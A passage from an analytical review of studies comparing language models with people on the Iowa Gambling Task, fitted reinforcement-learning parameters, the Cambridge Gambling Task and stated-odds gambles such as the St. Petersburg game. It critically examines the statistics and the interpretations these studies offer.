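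A rough calculation suggests how much luck helped these 48 students. If winnings follow a bell-shaped distribution, the top 2.7% average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Sullivan-Toole and colleagues measured scores a month apart and found a correlation of .37. If winnings are about as repeatable, the same students would average only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean in a second game, so a model that tied with them in the first game might well beat them in the second.

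However, finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that the models and the top students were equally good. With 48 players in each group, a standard test misses a true difference of half a standard deviation about 30% of the time.

So the same models can accurately be described as better than humans or as no better than human experts. Neither description means that a typical model beats a typical person, because the first leaves out the models that failed and the second leaves out nearly all the people. It would be fairer to compare all conditions with all students, and then the best few percent of each.

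### Small models, calm and angry

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026) is mainly about mood, but its calm players give the best evidence on small models. The study covers four open models, with between 4 and 20 billion parameters, in a game that uses the same treasure-chest story and the same hint as Li and colleagues. Each model played through three kinds of *agent*, meaning a program that decides what the model sees and when it reasons:

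- The Query agent writes out the full history each round and asks for a choice.
- The ReAct agent adds a short piece of reasoning before each choice and keeps it in the conversation.
- The Reflexion agent has the model update a brief note on strategy, using the last three rounds, before it chooses.

The table gives the average net scores without induced emotion, first for rounds 1 to 20 and then for rounds 21 to 40. The study reports these scores as counts, which are converted here to the scale from −1 to +1. Each pair of averages comes from 18 runs.

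| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.07, then 0.39 | −0.11, then 0.21 | −0.23, then 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.11, then −0.14 | 0.06, then 0.18 | −0.11, then 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.07, then −0.13 | 0.00, then 0.00 | 0.00, then 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.07, then −0.13 | −0.11, then −0.03 | 0.07, then 0.18 |

The study describes improvement across all conditions, but in these figures only eight of the 12 improved. Three got slightly worse and one did not change. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. GPT-oss-20b, the largest of the four models, clearly learned, and learned most with the Reflexion agent. The study finds that this agent's learning curve is closest to that of the healthy adults in the original Iowa experiment.

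Qwen2.5-7B with the ReAct agent, the case that did not change, scored exactly zero in both halves of every calm game and finished with the same number of points it started with. Going round the four decks in order would produce this result, because the gains and losses from ten cards of each deck cancel out. The model was probably following a fixed routine and ignoring the results, rather than choosing at random.

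The Query agent is the closest to Li and colleagues' set-up, yet three of the four models using it drew more from the bad decks than from the good ones. One likely reason is the difference in model size. Another is that Li and colleagues asked for written reasons before each choice, while the Query agent was prompted for only a letter. The two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

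Forty rounds is also short for a task about late losses, because a player can draw often from deck B and still finish ahead. Three of the conditions with negative net scores ended with more points than they started with, although the gains were smaller than the margins of error.

The calm players' choices are also relevant to the argument about loss frequency. Across different arrangements of the decks, they leaned towards decks with rare losses, including deck B when it was a losing deck. This preference looks much more like the human pattern than a departure from it, although label bias may account for some of the effect.

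To induce an emotion, the study had the model describe in about 100 words an imagined scene that would make it angry, without naming the feeling. The program then placed that text in the conversation as the model's reply to "How are you feeling right now?" and started the game. Three human readers sorted 80 such scenes into four emotions and were right 95% of the time on average. This shows that the text expressed the intended emotion, but not that the model was in any corresponding state.

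Anger had no reliable effect on average. Two of the 48 comparisons between angry and calm players were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance if anger had no effect. Both significant results came from Qwen3-4B with the ReAct agent.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With the Reflexion agent, the test was likely to detect an effect only if anger changed at least three or four choices out of 20. All three Llama agents also scored 4 to 5 points lower over 40 rounds when angry. Differences this large would each occur by chance about 15% of the time, so anger may still have a small effect on Llama.

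The study also reports some narrower effects. When GPT-oss-20b had made poor choices in the first 20 rounds, the angry Reflexion agent recovered less in the next 20 than the calm one. With the Query agent, anger made Qwen2.5-7B settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier but made GPT-oss-20b settle later. The researchers looked for these effects after finding no general pattern, so they are better treated as ideas to test in new runs than as findings about anger.

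### A game with second chances

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of the Iowa task for *Reflection-Bench*, a set of seven psychological tasks for language models. In their version, the player picks a deck, sees the result, and may then stay or choose again, with only the final choice counting. The team tested 16 models, mostly twice per prompt, and scored them from 0 to 100 on a mix of how they reacted to losses and how much they earned.

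The scores varied widely, both between models and between prompts for the same model. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score, 80.8, when it could answer freely, and Qwen-2.5-14B had the lowest, 25.9, when asked to think step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.6 when told to give only its choice, but 37.0 when it could answer freely, because it often stayed with a deck that had just produced a loss. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 75.5 to 41.9 between the same two prompts. Most scores come from only two runs, so some of these gaps are probably noise.

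Step-by-step reasoning seems to have improved performance in two conditions of the study by Zhang and colleagues, but it helped little here. Of the 12 models that played with all three kinds of prompt, only three did best with the step-by-step prompt.

These results are hard to compare with the others because a second chance changes which deck is best. In this version, each card from B pays $100 and has a one-in-ten chance of costing $1,250, while D pays $50 with a one-in-ten chance of costing $200. With a single choice, B still loses money on average, and D gains $30 a card. But suppose that staying means keeping the result just shown, as the instructions seem to imply. A player can then open with B, keep the $100 nine times in ten, and switch to D whenever the loss appears:

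0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93

Starting with D and switching to C after a loss earns only $47.50 on average. Deck B, the trap in the original game, is now the best deck to start with. A model that does well in *Reflection-Bench* may therefore be good at reacting to a loss it can see and undo, which is a different skill from learning to avoid a deck before the next loss comes.

### Models released in 2026

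None of these four studies tested a model released in 2026. Li, Zhang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, as did *Reflection-Bench*. Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2026 but used models about as old. The emotion study is from July 2026, but its newest models are from mid-2025 and were small even then.

Work on newer models seems to have begun. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) evaluates agents in interactive psychological environments, and its references include GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both from 2026, as well as the pooled Iowa data on 617 healthy people. Newer models may well do better, but the standard game would barely show it, because four of the five models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested already chose good decks more than 95% of the time by the end. Further progress would have to appear in how soon a model stops choosing deck B, or in how well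 it plays without a hint.

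## What do fitted learning models reveal about those choices?

A net score measures how well a player did, and a *learning model* is an attempt to explain why. It is a set of equations for how each outcome changes the value a player places on each deck, and how those values lead to the next choice. The equations contain a few adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, which stand for things like memory and dislike of losses. Researchers fit the model by finding the parameter values that make the player's actual choices most likely. Li et al. and Zhang et al. both did this for language models on the Iowa Gambling Task. Both found that language models respond more to the size of wins and losses than students do, and choose more consistently. Their findings on memory seem to conflict, and it is unclear whether the parameters mean the same thing for a language model as for a person.

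### From an outcome to a choice

Li and colleagues used the *prospect valence learning model*, which has four parameters. It begins by turning the net outcome of a round, x, into a *utility*, which is how good or bad that outcome is for the player:

u = x^α if x is zero or more

u = −λ × |x|^α if x is a loss

The parameter α (alpha) is outcome sensitivity. When α is 1, winning $100 is twice as good as winning $50. When α is 0.5, utility is the square root of the amount, and $100 is only 1.4 times as good as $50. When α approaches zero, all gains count about the same, and so do all losses (Steingroever, Wetzels and Wagenmakers, 2013, *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task*). The parameter λ (lambda) is loss aversion. A loss counts for more than a gain of the same size when λ is above 1, and for less when λ is below 1.

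The utility then changes the value, E, of the decks. Li and colleagues used the *decay rule*:

new E = A × old E + u, for the deck just chosen

new E = A × old E, for the other three decks

Here A is the share of the old value that is kept each round. An outcome loses half its weight in about two rounds if A is 0.7, and in about 34 rounds if A is 0.98.

The main alternative is the *delta rule*, which changes only the chosen deck:

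new E = old E + A × (u − old E)

The delta rule moves the deck's value part of the way towards the latest outcome. With A at 0.1, the value is a slow-moving average of many cards, and with A at 0.9 it mostly reflects the last one. A high A therefore means a short memory under the delta rule, whereas it means a long one under the decay rule.

Inconsistent names for A add to the confusion. *Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain* calls A a learning rate in the delta version and a decay parameter in the decay version. Ahn, Haines and Zhang (2017) call A in the decay version a recency parameter in *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, which describes the software that Li and colleagues followed. Li and colleagues use the decay rule but call A the learning rate.

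Finally, the values determine how likely the player is to choose each deck:

probability of deck j = exp(θ × E of deck j) ÷ the sum of exp(θ × E) over all four decks

where θ = 3^c − 1

The parameter c is *choice consistency*. Suppose there are only two decks, with values of 2 and 1. At c = 0 the player picks between them at random. At c = 1 she takes the better one 88% of the time, and at c = 2 she almost always does.

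### Three ways to end up choosing deck B

Under these equations, a player who knows exactly what the decks pay can still prefer a deck that loses money. Ten cards from deck B bring nine net gains of $100 and one net loss of $1,150. Ten cards from deck D bring nine net gains of $50 and one net loss of $200. The table shows the summed utilities with λ set to 1.

| Outcome sensitivity | Ten cards from B | Ten cards from D |
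|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 900 − 1,150 = −250 | 450 − 200 = +250 |
| α = 0.5 | 90 − 33.9 = +56.1 | 63.6 − 14.1 = +49.5 |

With α at 0.5, the big loss shrinks much more than the wins do, and B is slightly better than D. But if λ rises above about 1.33, D is better again.

Suppose a player with α at 1 has drawn eight cards from each deck without a loss. Her totals are +800 for B and +400 for D, so she also picks B. She doesn't know about the loss, whereas the player with α at 0.5 prefers B despite knowing about it.

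We can tell the two players apart in the fit mainly by what they do after the loss. If we ignore decay, her value for B falls from 800 to −350 and she leaves, while his falls from 80 to about 46 and he may well stay. But a player who draws from B for all 80 rounds of a game incurs its loss only about eight times, and one who leaves after the first loss may never incur it again. The estimate of α can therefore depend heavily on a few choices.

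Forgetting can also lead a player back to B. For example, in a game with only decks B and D, a player with α and λ at 1 might draw eight wins and then the loss from B, switch to D, and draw eight wins and a loss there too. If A is 0.7, her value for B has faded from −930 to −38 by then, while D has just dropped to −90, so B looks better. If A is 0.98, B is still at −349 and D is at +166, so she has no reason to go back.

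### Counting wins and checking neglected decks

Psychologists have extended these equations because they describe some human behavior poorly. One extension is the *outcome-representation learning model*, which Haines, Vassileva and Ahn introduced in 2018. *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model's equations and combines it with a language model. For each deck, the learning model tracks the average payoff and how often the deck comes out ahead, scoring each card +1 for a net gain, −1 for a net loss and 0 for breaking even. It also has separate learning rates for gains and losses, and a term for the habit of repeating a choice.

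The frequency score may explain deck B's popularity. If the two learning rates are equal, the long-run score is 0.8 for B and D, 0.5 for C and 0 for A. This ranking fits much of how healthy people play.

The prospect valence model can produce the same behaviour in another way. When α is close to zero, all gains have about the same value, as do all losses, so the player in effect counts wins and losses. "Low outcome sensitivity" in one model and "a strong preference for frequent wins" in the other can therefore describe the same choices.

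Zhang and colleagues used the *value-plus-sequential-exploration model*, which Ligneul (2019) introduced in *Sequential exploration in the Iowa gambling task*. The model gives each deck a value based on past payoffs and an exploration score. The score changes the longer the player leaves the deck alone and resets when she draws from it. The model can therefore explain why a player might go back to B late in the game to check it, even though she values it less than D. A simpler model can explain that draw only as forgetting, random choice or a preference for B.

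### What Li and colleagues found

The table gives the average parameters that Li and colleagues estimated for their 120 students and for 120 runs of each language model. The third column is calculated from the averages for A.

| Player | Retention (A) | Rounds for an outcome to lose half its weight | Outcome sensitivity (α) | Loss aversion (λ) | Consistency (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.71 | 2 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
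| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 12 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 53 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 7 | 0.82 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 31 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 0.52 |

All five language models reportedly had higher retention, outcome sensitivity and consistency than the students, and all except GPT-4o had higher loss aversion.

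The gap in outcome sensitivity is the clearest. Every run of every language model had a higher estimate than every student.

The result on loss aversion is much weaker. The students' average λ is 1.10 but their median is 0.59, so most of them gave losses less weight than gains while a few gave them far more. Claude and Gemini have averages close to the students' and count as higher only because the statistical test compares ranks. GPT-4o's λ is below 1, so it is not loss-averse on this estimate. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 look clearly more loss-averse than the students. Gemini's higher consistency is just as doubtful, because its average matches the students' and only its median is higher.

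Li and colleagues concluded from late choices between decks C and D that language models give more weight than people to how often they lose. The outcome sensitivity figures contradict this, because the students' α of 0.32 brings them much closer than the models to simply counting wins and losses. With the students' average parameters and the original payoffs, ten cards from B are worth 28.6 and ten from D are worth 25.3, so a fully informed player would choose B, the losing deck. With GPT-4o's parameters, B is worth 135 and D is worth 262. The study used different payoffs, so these values don't predict what its players chose, but they do fit the human research on deck B.

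The estimates also look much more precise than they probably are. Retention has a standard deviation of 0.126 across the students but only 0.0015 across the GPT-4o runs. The fitting method is *hierarchical*, which means it estimates each player partly from the rest of the group and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. This is reasonable for short games, but if it has pulled the estimates for all 120 runs towards the same number, a standard test that treats them as independent will exaggerate the evidence for a difference.

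Consistency, c, measures how strictly a player follows the fitted values, but it is also hard to compare between players with different outcome sensitivity, α. In the table for decks B and D, the two totals are 500 apart when α is 1 and about 7 apart when α is 0.5. With the same c, a player whose α is 1 would therefore choose much more predictably than one whose α is 0.5, and the two may differ greatly in how often they switch decks.

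### Do people or language models remember more?

Zhang and colleagues mostly agree with Li and colleagues on value sensitivity and consistency. The language models in Zhang and colleagues' study were more sensitive to value than the students as a whole, about as sensitive as the 48 students who won the most, and more consistent in their choices than either group. The two studies seem to disagree about memory. Zhang and colleagues report a higher "inverse decay rate" in people, both in the whole sample and in the top 48, meaning that people retained past outcomes better than the models did.

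Li and colleagues call A a "learning rate", but under the decay rule a higher A means better retention. Their higher A for the language models therefore implies that the models retained past outcomes better than people did, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Readers could miss this conflict if they took "learning rate" at face value, because they might think that the models reacted faster to new outcomes, which would fit with people having longer memories. Li and colleagues do say that the models relied more on accumulated outcomes. But they also say that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the equation, because a lower A makes old outcomes fade faster.

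The two teams tested different language models, and differences in the task may also matter. Li and colleagues listed every past round in one block of text. Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier conversation and gave feedback on the previous draw, so the latest result may have stood out more. Their decks also changed during the game. When the bad decks get worse over time, old results make them look better than they are, so forgetting some of those results does less harm.

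The equations may explain much of the disagreement. *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* (Worthy, Pang and Byrne, 2013) points out that a decay rule mixes up choosing a deck because it seems best with simply repeating the last choice. If a language model settles on deck D and keeps drawing from it after a penalty, the fit will tend to raise A, whether the model was weighing its earlier wins or just repeating itself. This is because a higher A can keep D's value above B's after the penalty. In the two-deck example, A = 0.7 made D look worse than B right after the penalty, while A = 0.98 left D well ahead.

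In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the same staying can instead reflect a lack of interest in decks the player hasn't tried recently, so retention doesn't have to rise. This might be why they estimated shorter memories for language models than for people, although neither study tests it. Li and colleagues have made their data and code available, so someone could fit both sets of equations to the same games. If switching equations reversed the ranking of people and language models on memory, the disagreement between the studies would come mostly from the equations.

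Zhang and colleagues suggest that people's better retention may come from emotional signals like the proposed somatic markers, which language models lack. Choices and payoffs alone can't show that, because an emotional signal, a good memory and a written note would all let an old loss affect a later choice, and each would appear as slow decay in the equations.

### Checking the equations

A model can fit the choices well and still have the wrong parameter values. In a *parameter recovery* test, researchers choose parameter values, use the equations to simulate players with those values, and fit the same equations to the simulated choices. If the fit is reliable, it should return roughly the values they chose.

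Zuo and colleagues did this for the outcome-representation model, using values based on amphetamine users, heroin users and healthy adults. The table shows the average correlation between the true and recovered values, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Parameter | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Learning rate for gains | 0.68 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.69 |
| Forgetting | 0.71 |
| Preference for frequent wins | 0.87 |
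| Habit of repeating a choice | 0.92 |

The abstract calls this "excellent parameter identifiability", but a correlation of 0.68 means that the true values explain less than half of the variation in the recovered ones. The learning and forgetting parameters, which matter most for claims about learning from late losses, are recovered least accurately. The test also favors good recovery, because the simulated players follow the model's equations.

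These figures are weak evidence about language models' own choices. In BioLLMAgent, the parameters are fitted to human data, and the language model contributes only a fixed preference among the decks, with a weight of 25%. In the neutral version, the prompt instructs the language model to choose evenly among the decks and not to learn from earlier results. GPT-4o followed this prompt closely, so its contribution was almost flat, and the combined system unsurprisingly behaved very much like the equations alone. Zuo and colleagues report that recovery got worse when the language model's weight went above 30%.

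Li and colleagues report that their estimates converged, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting procedure settled on the same answer. Convergence is necessary, but that answer can still be misleading. They don't report a recovery test or fit a competing model to the card game.

Fitting competing models matters because the same choices can produce very different parameter estimates. When Worthy and colleagues fitted the prospect valence model to the same human players under both update rules, the average λ was 1.12 with the delta rule and 2.56 with the decay rule. A researcher's choice of rule would therefore determine whether people appeared to weigh gains and losses about equally or to be strongly loss-averse. Li and colleagues also used a decay rule but report a λ of 1.10 for their students, so even the same equations don't give a stable human benchmark across samples and fitting methods.

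Zhang and colleagues found that the value-plus-sequential-exploration model beat four others for both people and language models, on how accurately it predicted choices and on scores that penalize extra parameters. The penalty is necessary because any added parameter can improve the fit by following noise. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common score of this kind, each extra parameter adds a penalty of about 4.6 points over 100 choices, so a model with three more parameters must improve the fit by almost 14 points to match the simpler model's score.

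A model comparison can show only that one model is better than the others tried. In Ligneul's study, the same model reproduced 59.2% of human choices, against 58.7% for an older model with three more parameters and 25% for guessing. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Ligneul then simulated players from the fitted parameters and fitted the models again. Choices derived from the simulated games matched the real players' choices 42.5% of the time for his model and 39% for the older one, a significant difference. His model is probably better, but it still fails to reproduce many human choices.

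High predictive accuracy is easier to achieve when the player is a language model, and it is weaker evidence that a learning model is right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last ten draws, always predicting D would be right 88% of the time without explaining how Claude learned. A learning model for such a player should at least predict better than the rule that each choice repeats the last one, especially in the early rounds and just after losses.

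A tougher test is to predict choices that were not used in the fit. A researcher might fit the first 40 rounds and predict the other 40, or fit one task and predict another. In a 2008 study that Zhang and colleagues cite, Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues estimated each person's parameters from one of two card games and used them to predict the same person's choices in the other. Models with the curved utility function generalized well, but the best learning rule depended on whether the aim was to predict the next choice or a whole sequence. For language models, predicting across tasks in this way would directly test whether a fitted λ reflects a lasting dislike of losses or only the decks and prompt used to fit it.

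### A player that can reread everything

These learning models assume a player who keeps a rough impression of each deck and updates it after every card. Neither update rule describes a language model that calculates averages from the full history in its prompt. Suppose the language model has drawn 20 cards from deck C, averaging +25, and two from deck D, both +50. If it compares averages, it picks D. The decay rule adds up utilities, so even with perfect retention and α at 1, it values C at 500 and D at 100, and predicts C. The delta rule would produce a true average only if A were 1/n on the nth draw from a deck, but the prospect valence model keeps A fixed.

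The fit will still return parameters for this player. A player who adds up points exactly and ignores none of them should have A and α close to 1, and the language models in Li and colleagues' table have roughly those values. The models' "greater sensitivity to outcomes" may be little more than arithmetic on a written record, which the students didn't have. But arithmetic alone should also give a λ of 1, and the estimates for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are well above that, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The hint to avoid bad chests may have made these two models quicker to abandon a deck after a loss.

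A language model can also follow a plan that no fixed set of parameters describes, such as trying each chest five times and then staying with the best. The parameters are fitted only to the choices and payoffs. The written reasons that Li and colleagues collected could reveal such plans, though a written reason is not always the true cause of a choice.

Simpler measures can show, without assuming an update rule, that people and language models play differently. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, compared 97 people with 150 runs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 short tasks. They measured details such as how often a player repeats a choice after a win or switches after a loss. On the 13 tasks where people and models performed about equally well, a classifier using these details had an 88% chance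 of ranking a random person as more human than a random model run. With performance scores alone, the chance was 55%, close to guessing. The Iowa task was included, but its ten draws were too few to show much about late losses.

Similar measurements don't prove that two players choose in the same way, either. Rmus and colleagues trained language models directly to match people's average behaviour on these details. The remaining gap was small on the training tasks, at 0.22 standard deviations, but it was 0.66 on other tasks, no better than for models trained only to copy individual human choices. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, which tests 28 language models on a bet with an infinite expected payoff. People typically pay only a little to play it, but a language model that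 also looks cautious may not have reached its answer in the same way.

Researchers could take a finished game, shuffle the earlier rounds in the language model's prompt, and ask for its next choice again, which they can't do with a person. A model that averages each deck's outcomes should choose the same deck whatever the order. A model that gives less weight to older rounds should be more likely to avoid B when its loss is among the latest rounds than when it is near the start. The test would need many orders and repeated answers to keep position bias from distorting the result. It would show fairly directly whether the decay in the equations corresponds to anything the language model does.

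## What do choices with stated odds show about risk preference?

When a prompt states the odds, a language model doesn't have to learn them, so slow learning or a short memory can't explain a poor choice. Three explanations remain: a preference for more or less spread in outcomes, arithmetic on the numbers in the prompt, or a habit such as picking the first option. The strongest models trained to reason mostly choose the option with the higher expected value, which could reflect either risk neutrality or just arithmetic. Many other models change their choices when the same gambles appear in a different order or format, so they don't show a stable risk preference either.

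### What a gamble is worth

Suppose a gamble gives a player a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is 10 tokens. To find out what the gamble is worth to her, a researcher offers her different sure amounts instead. If she finds 8 sure tokens exactly as good as the gamble, 8 tokens is her *certainty equivalent*. A certainty equivalent below 10 means she avoids risk here, one above 10 means she seeks it, and exactly 10 means she is risk-neutral.

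One certainty equivalent can mislead, because players may also distort the odds. *Probability weighting* means treating a stated probability as if it were larger or smaller than it is. A common formula is:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ (gamma) is 1, the player takes the odds at face value. When γ is 0.8, a 5% chance counts as about 9%, a 50% chance as about 48%, and a 95% chance as about 90%.

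A player with γ at 0.8 who values each token equally would value the 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 9.7 tokens, just under its expected value of 10, so she would look very slightly cautious. But she would value a 5% chance of 200 tokens at about 17, although its expected value is also 10, so she would look strongly risk-seeking. Researchers need gambles with a range of probabilities to distinguish a taste for variable payoffs from distorted weighting of the odds.

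### The same gamble as odds and as a list

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

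Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. Sometimes the prompt stated the odds, and sometimes it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random using the same odds. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice. This produced 324 questions, which they put to each model ten times.

The best-known commercial models split into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are *reasoning models*, trained to work through problems before answering. Their choices correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary player who always takes the option with the higher expected value. For the four *conversational models*, which lack that training, the correlation was below 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with the imaginary player's, probably because the pairs were chosen to bring out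 human departures from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like people. The closest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made choices that correlated at 0.42 with theirs.

The three commercial reasoning models stayed fairly close to expected value when they read lists instead of odds, although Gemini moved more than the other two. The conversational models moved much further away from it. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed sharply, though they generally stayed closer to expected value than the conversational models did. People, in contrast, chose more by expected value when they saw lists.

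Some change is reasonable, because a short list can make the worse option look better. In the first pair, the expected values differ by only 0.36, while the average of 20 random payoffs from option A typically differs from its expected value by about 10. A model that averages the list correctly may therefore choose B. But both groups read the same lists, so sampling error doesn't explain why the conversational models changed more.

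The difference seems to come largely from training in mathematics. Ge and colleagues compared related open models, such as the standard and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the mathematically trained models consistently chose more like the expected-value player. The conversational models' choices also depended strongly on the order of the options and on whether the same amounts appeared as gains or losses. Reordering the options doesn't change the gamble, so a risk preference can't explain the order effect.

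The study also fitted equations to the choices, with σ (sigma) for risk preference and γ (gamma) for probability weighting. A σ below 1 normally suggests caution, and one above 1 risk-seeking. With stated odds, GPT-5.1 has a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, while the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think has a σ of 1.33 and a γ of 1.16. Both models' fitted values favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, even though σ suggests caution for GPT-5.1 and risk-seeking for Olmo-3-7B-Think.

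Three pairs are too few to distinguish between these descriptions. The reported 95% interval for GPT-5.1's σ, from 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise, and the raw choices are much better evidence here than the fitted values.

### What the gap means for the Iowa task

The Iowa game gives a language model a list of past outcomes. Suppose a model prefers deck D to deck B when it reads their odds, but prefers B when it reads a representative list of cards from each. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so risk preference can't explain the change. The model may have added up the list wrongly, given too much weight to the last few cards, or overlooked the one large loss.

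A conversational model's Iowa score is therefore weak evidence of risk preference, even if the model plays consistently. A model that chooses similarly from stated odds and from lists of outcomes is easier to interpret, but if it chooses by expected value in both cases, its Iowa score mainly shows that it can compare averages.

The gap is not the only problem, because the models in this study read finished lists, whereas a player in the Iowa Gambling Task chooses which decks to sample. A player who stays with deck B during its opening run of wins may see too few cards from deck D to compare the two decks fairly. Researchers could check for the gap by asking the same model to choose between the decks with their odds stated, which takes only a few extra prompts.

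### Flat bets in the Cambridge task

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees how the ten boxes are split before she bets, so no such check is needed. Li and colleagues gave the task to 120 students and the same five models they tested on the Iowa game. The models picked the more common type of box almost every time, while the students did so less reliably, especially when the split was six to four.

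The students bet cautiously at six to four and raised their bets a lot as the odds improved. The models changed their bets much less. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, and GPT-4o generally bet less than 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30% but bet noticeably more at the best odds.

Li and colleagues call this a lack of risk adjustment, which they note is linked to addiction and depression in people. But a risk-neutral player has no reason to adjust, because betting the maximum of 95% always gives the highest average score. The study uses this strategy as its own benchmark for the best play.

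The bets can't establish the study's conclusion that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were "risk-seeking", because risk-neutral and risk-seeking players would both bet 95%, the largest bet the task allows. The study bases this conclusion on fitted parameters, but the risk-aversion parameter also falls to nearly zero for a player who bets 95% just to maximize the average payoff.

GPT-4o's bets are harder to explain because they were moderate and stayed about the same as the odds changed. A risk-neutral player would have bet more, and a cautious player would normally have bet more at nine to one than at six to four. A habit of choosing middling bets fits these results better than either preference. The pattern held across 19 variants of the prompt, so a choice pattern can be stable without being a sensible response to risk.

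### Betting 95% at six to four

Whether a 95% bet is sensible depends on what the player wants to maximize. At six to four, she has a 60% chance of multiplying her points by 1.95 and a 40% chance of keeping only 5% of them. Her average result after one round is:

0.6 × 1.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 1.19

So her points grow by 19% a round on average. Over a long game, though, about 60% of her rounds will be wins and 40% losses. Because each result multiplies what she already has, her typical growth per round is:

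1.95^0.6 × 0.05^0.4 ≈ 0.45

On a typical path, she loses more than half her points each round. The table shows how 100 points change over eight rounds, the length of a phase in the study, if the odds are six to four in every round. The calculation omits the game's rounding to whole points.

| Wins in eight rounds | Chance | Points at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7% | 20,906 |
| 7 | 9.0% | 536 |
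| 6 | 20.9% | 14 |
| 5 or fewer | 68.5% | Less than 1 |

The average final score is about 402, but she finishes ahead in only about one game in nine. Almost nine-tenths of the average comes from the 1.7% of games in which she wins every round.

A player who wanted her points to grow fastest on a typical path would bet a fraction of them equal to twice her chance of winning minus 1, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. She would bet 20% of her points when the odds are six to four in her favor and 80% when they are nine to one. At six to four, her points would grow by about 4% a round on average and 2% on a typical path.

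The students' rising bets look more like this rule, though they may not have known it. They also had a practical reason to protect their points. Their bonus typically ranged from 5 to 25 yuan, so a score of 20,906 presumably wouldn't have earned them 200 times as much as a score of 100.

The models were told to maximize their points in each phase and that the phase scores would be added together. Read literally, these instructions favour betting 95%. That bet is risk-neutral if the goal is the highest average and reckless if the goal is to have points left at the end, so a researcher describing it has to state the goal.

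### A cautious answer without caution

Huang and colleagues pushed the conflict between averages and typical results further with the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The game's expected value is infinite, so a player who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play. People usually offer only a small amount.

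The study asked 28 language models, some from as late as April 2026, for the most they would pay. Most answered without a separate reasoning step. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite amount, with a median of $10. At a temperature of 0, 25 did, with a median of $20. On this evidence alone, most of the models look about as cautious as people.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected value to $21. This version never pays more than the original and occasionally pays less, so anyone who prefers more money to less should offer the same amount or a smaller one for it. But 26 of the 28 models at a temperature of 0.7 offered exactly the expected value, and the median offer rose from $10 for the original game to $21 for the limited one.

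No consistent attitude to risk can explain that. More likely, the models used the expected value when it was finite and otherwise gave a small, reasonable-sounding amount, perhaps because people who write about this game usually give small amounts.

Results from other versions of the prompt also make the original caution look superficial. When the prompt gave the player $100 or $10,000, the study classed 13 of the 28 models as bidding nearly everything they had. When it gave the player $10,000 and allowed 100 plays, about half the models bid $100 a play, the most they could afford on every play. Asking a model to imagine being human helped in some cases, but 73 of 112 response patterns stayed in the same category.

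The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between versions, because Huang and colleagues used earlier research to infer what people would do instead of giving them the same prompts. The doubling of the median offer is a problem whatever people would do, because it comes from the models' own answers to two closely related questions.

### How training changes the fitted profile

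Successive OpenAI models also seem to have moved towards choosing by expected value, at least up to GPT-4.1. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (January 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 747 people. Each player made 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and rated their happiness after every two or three choices.

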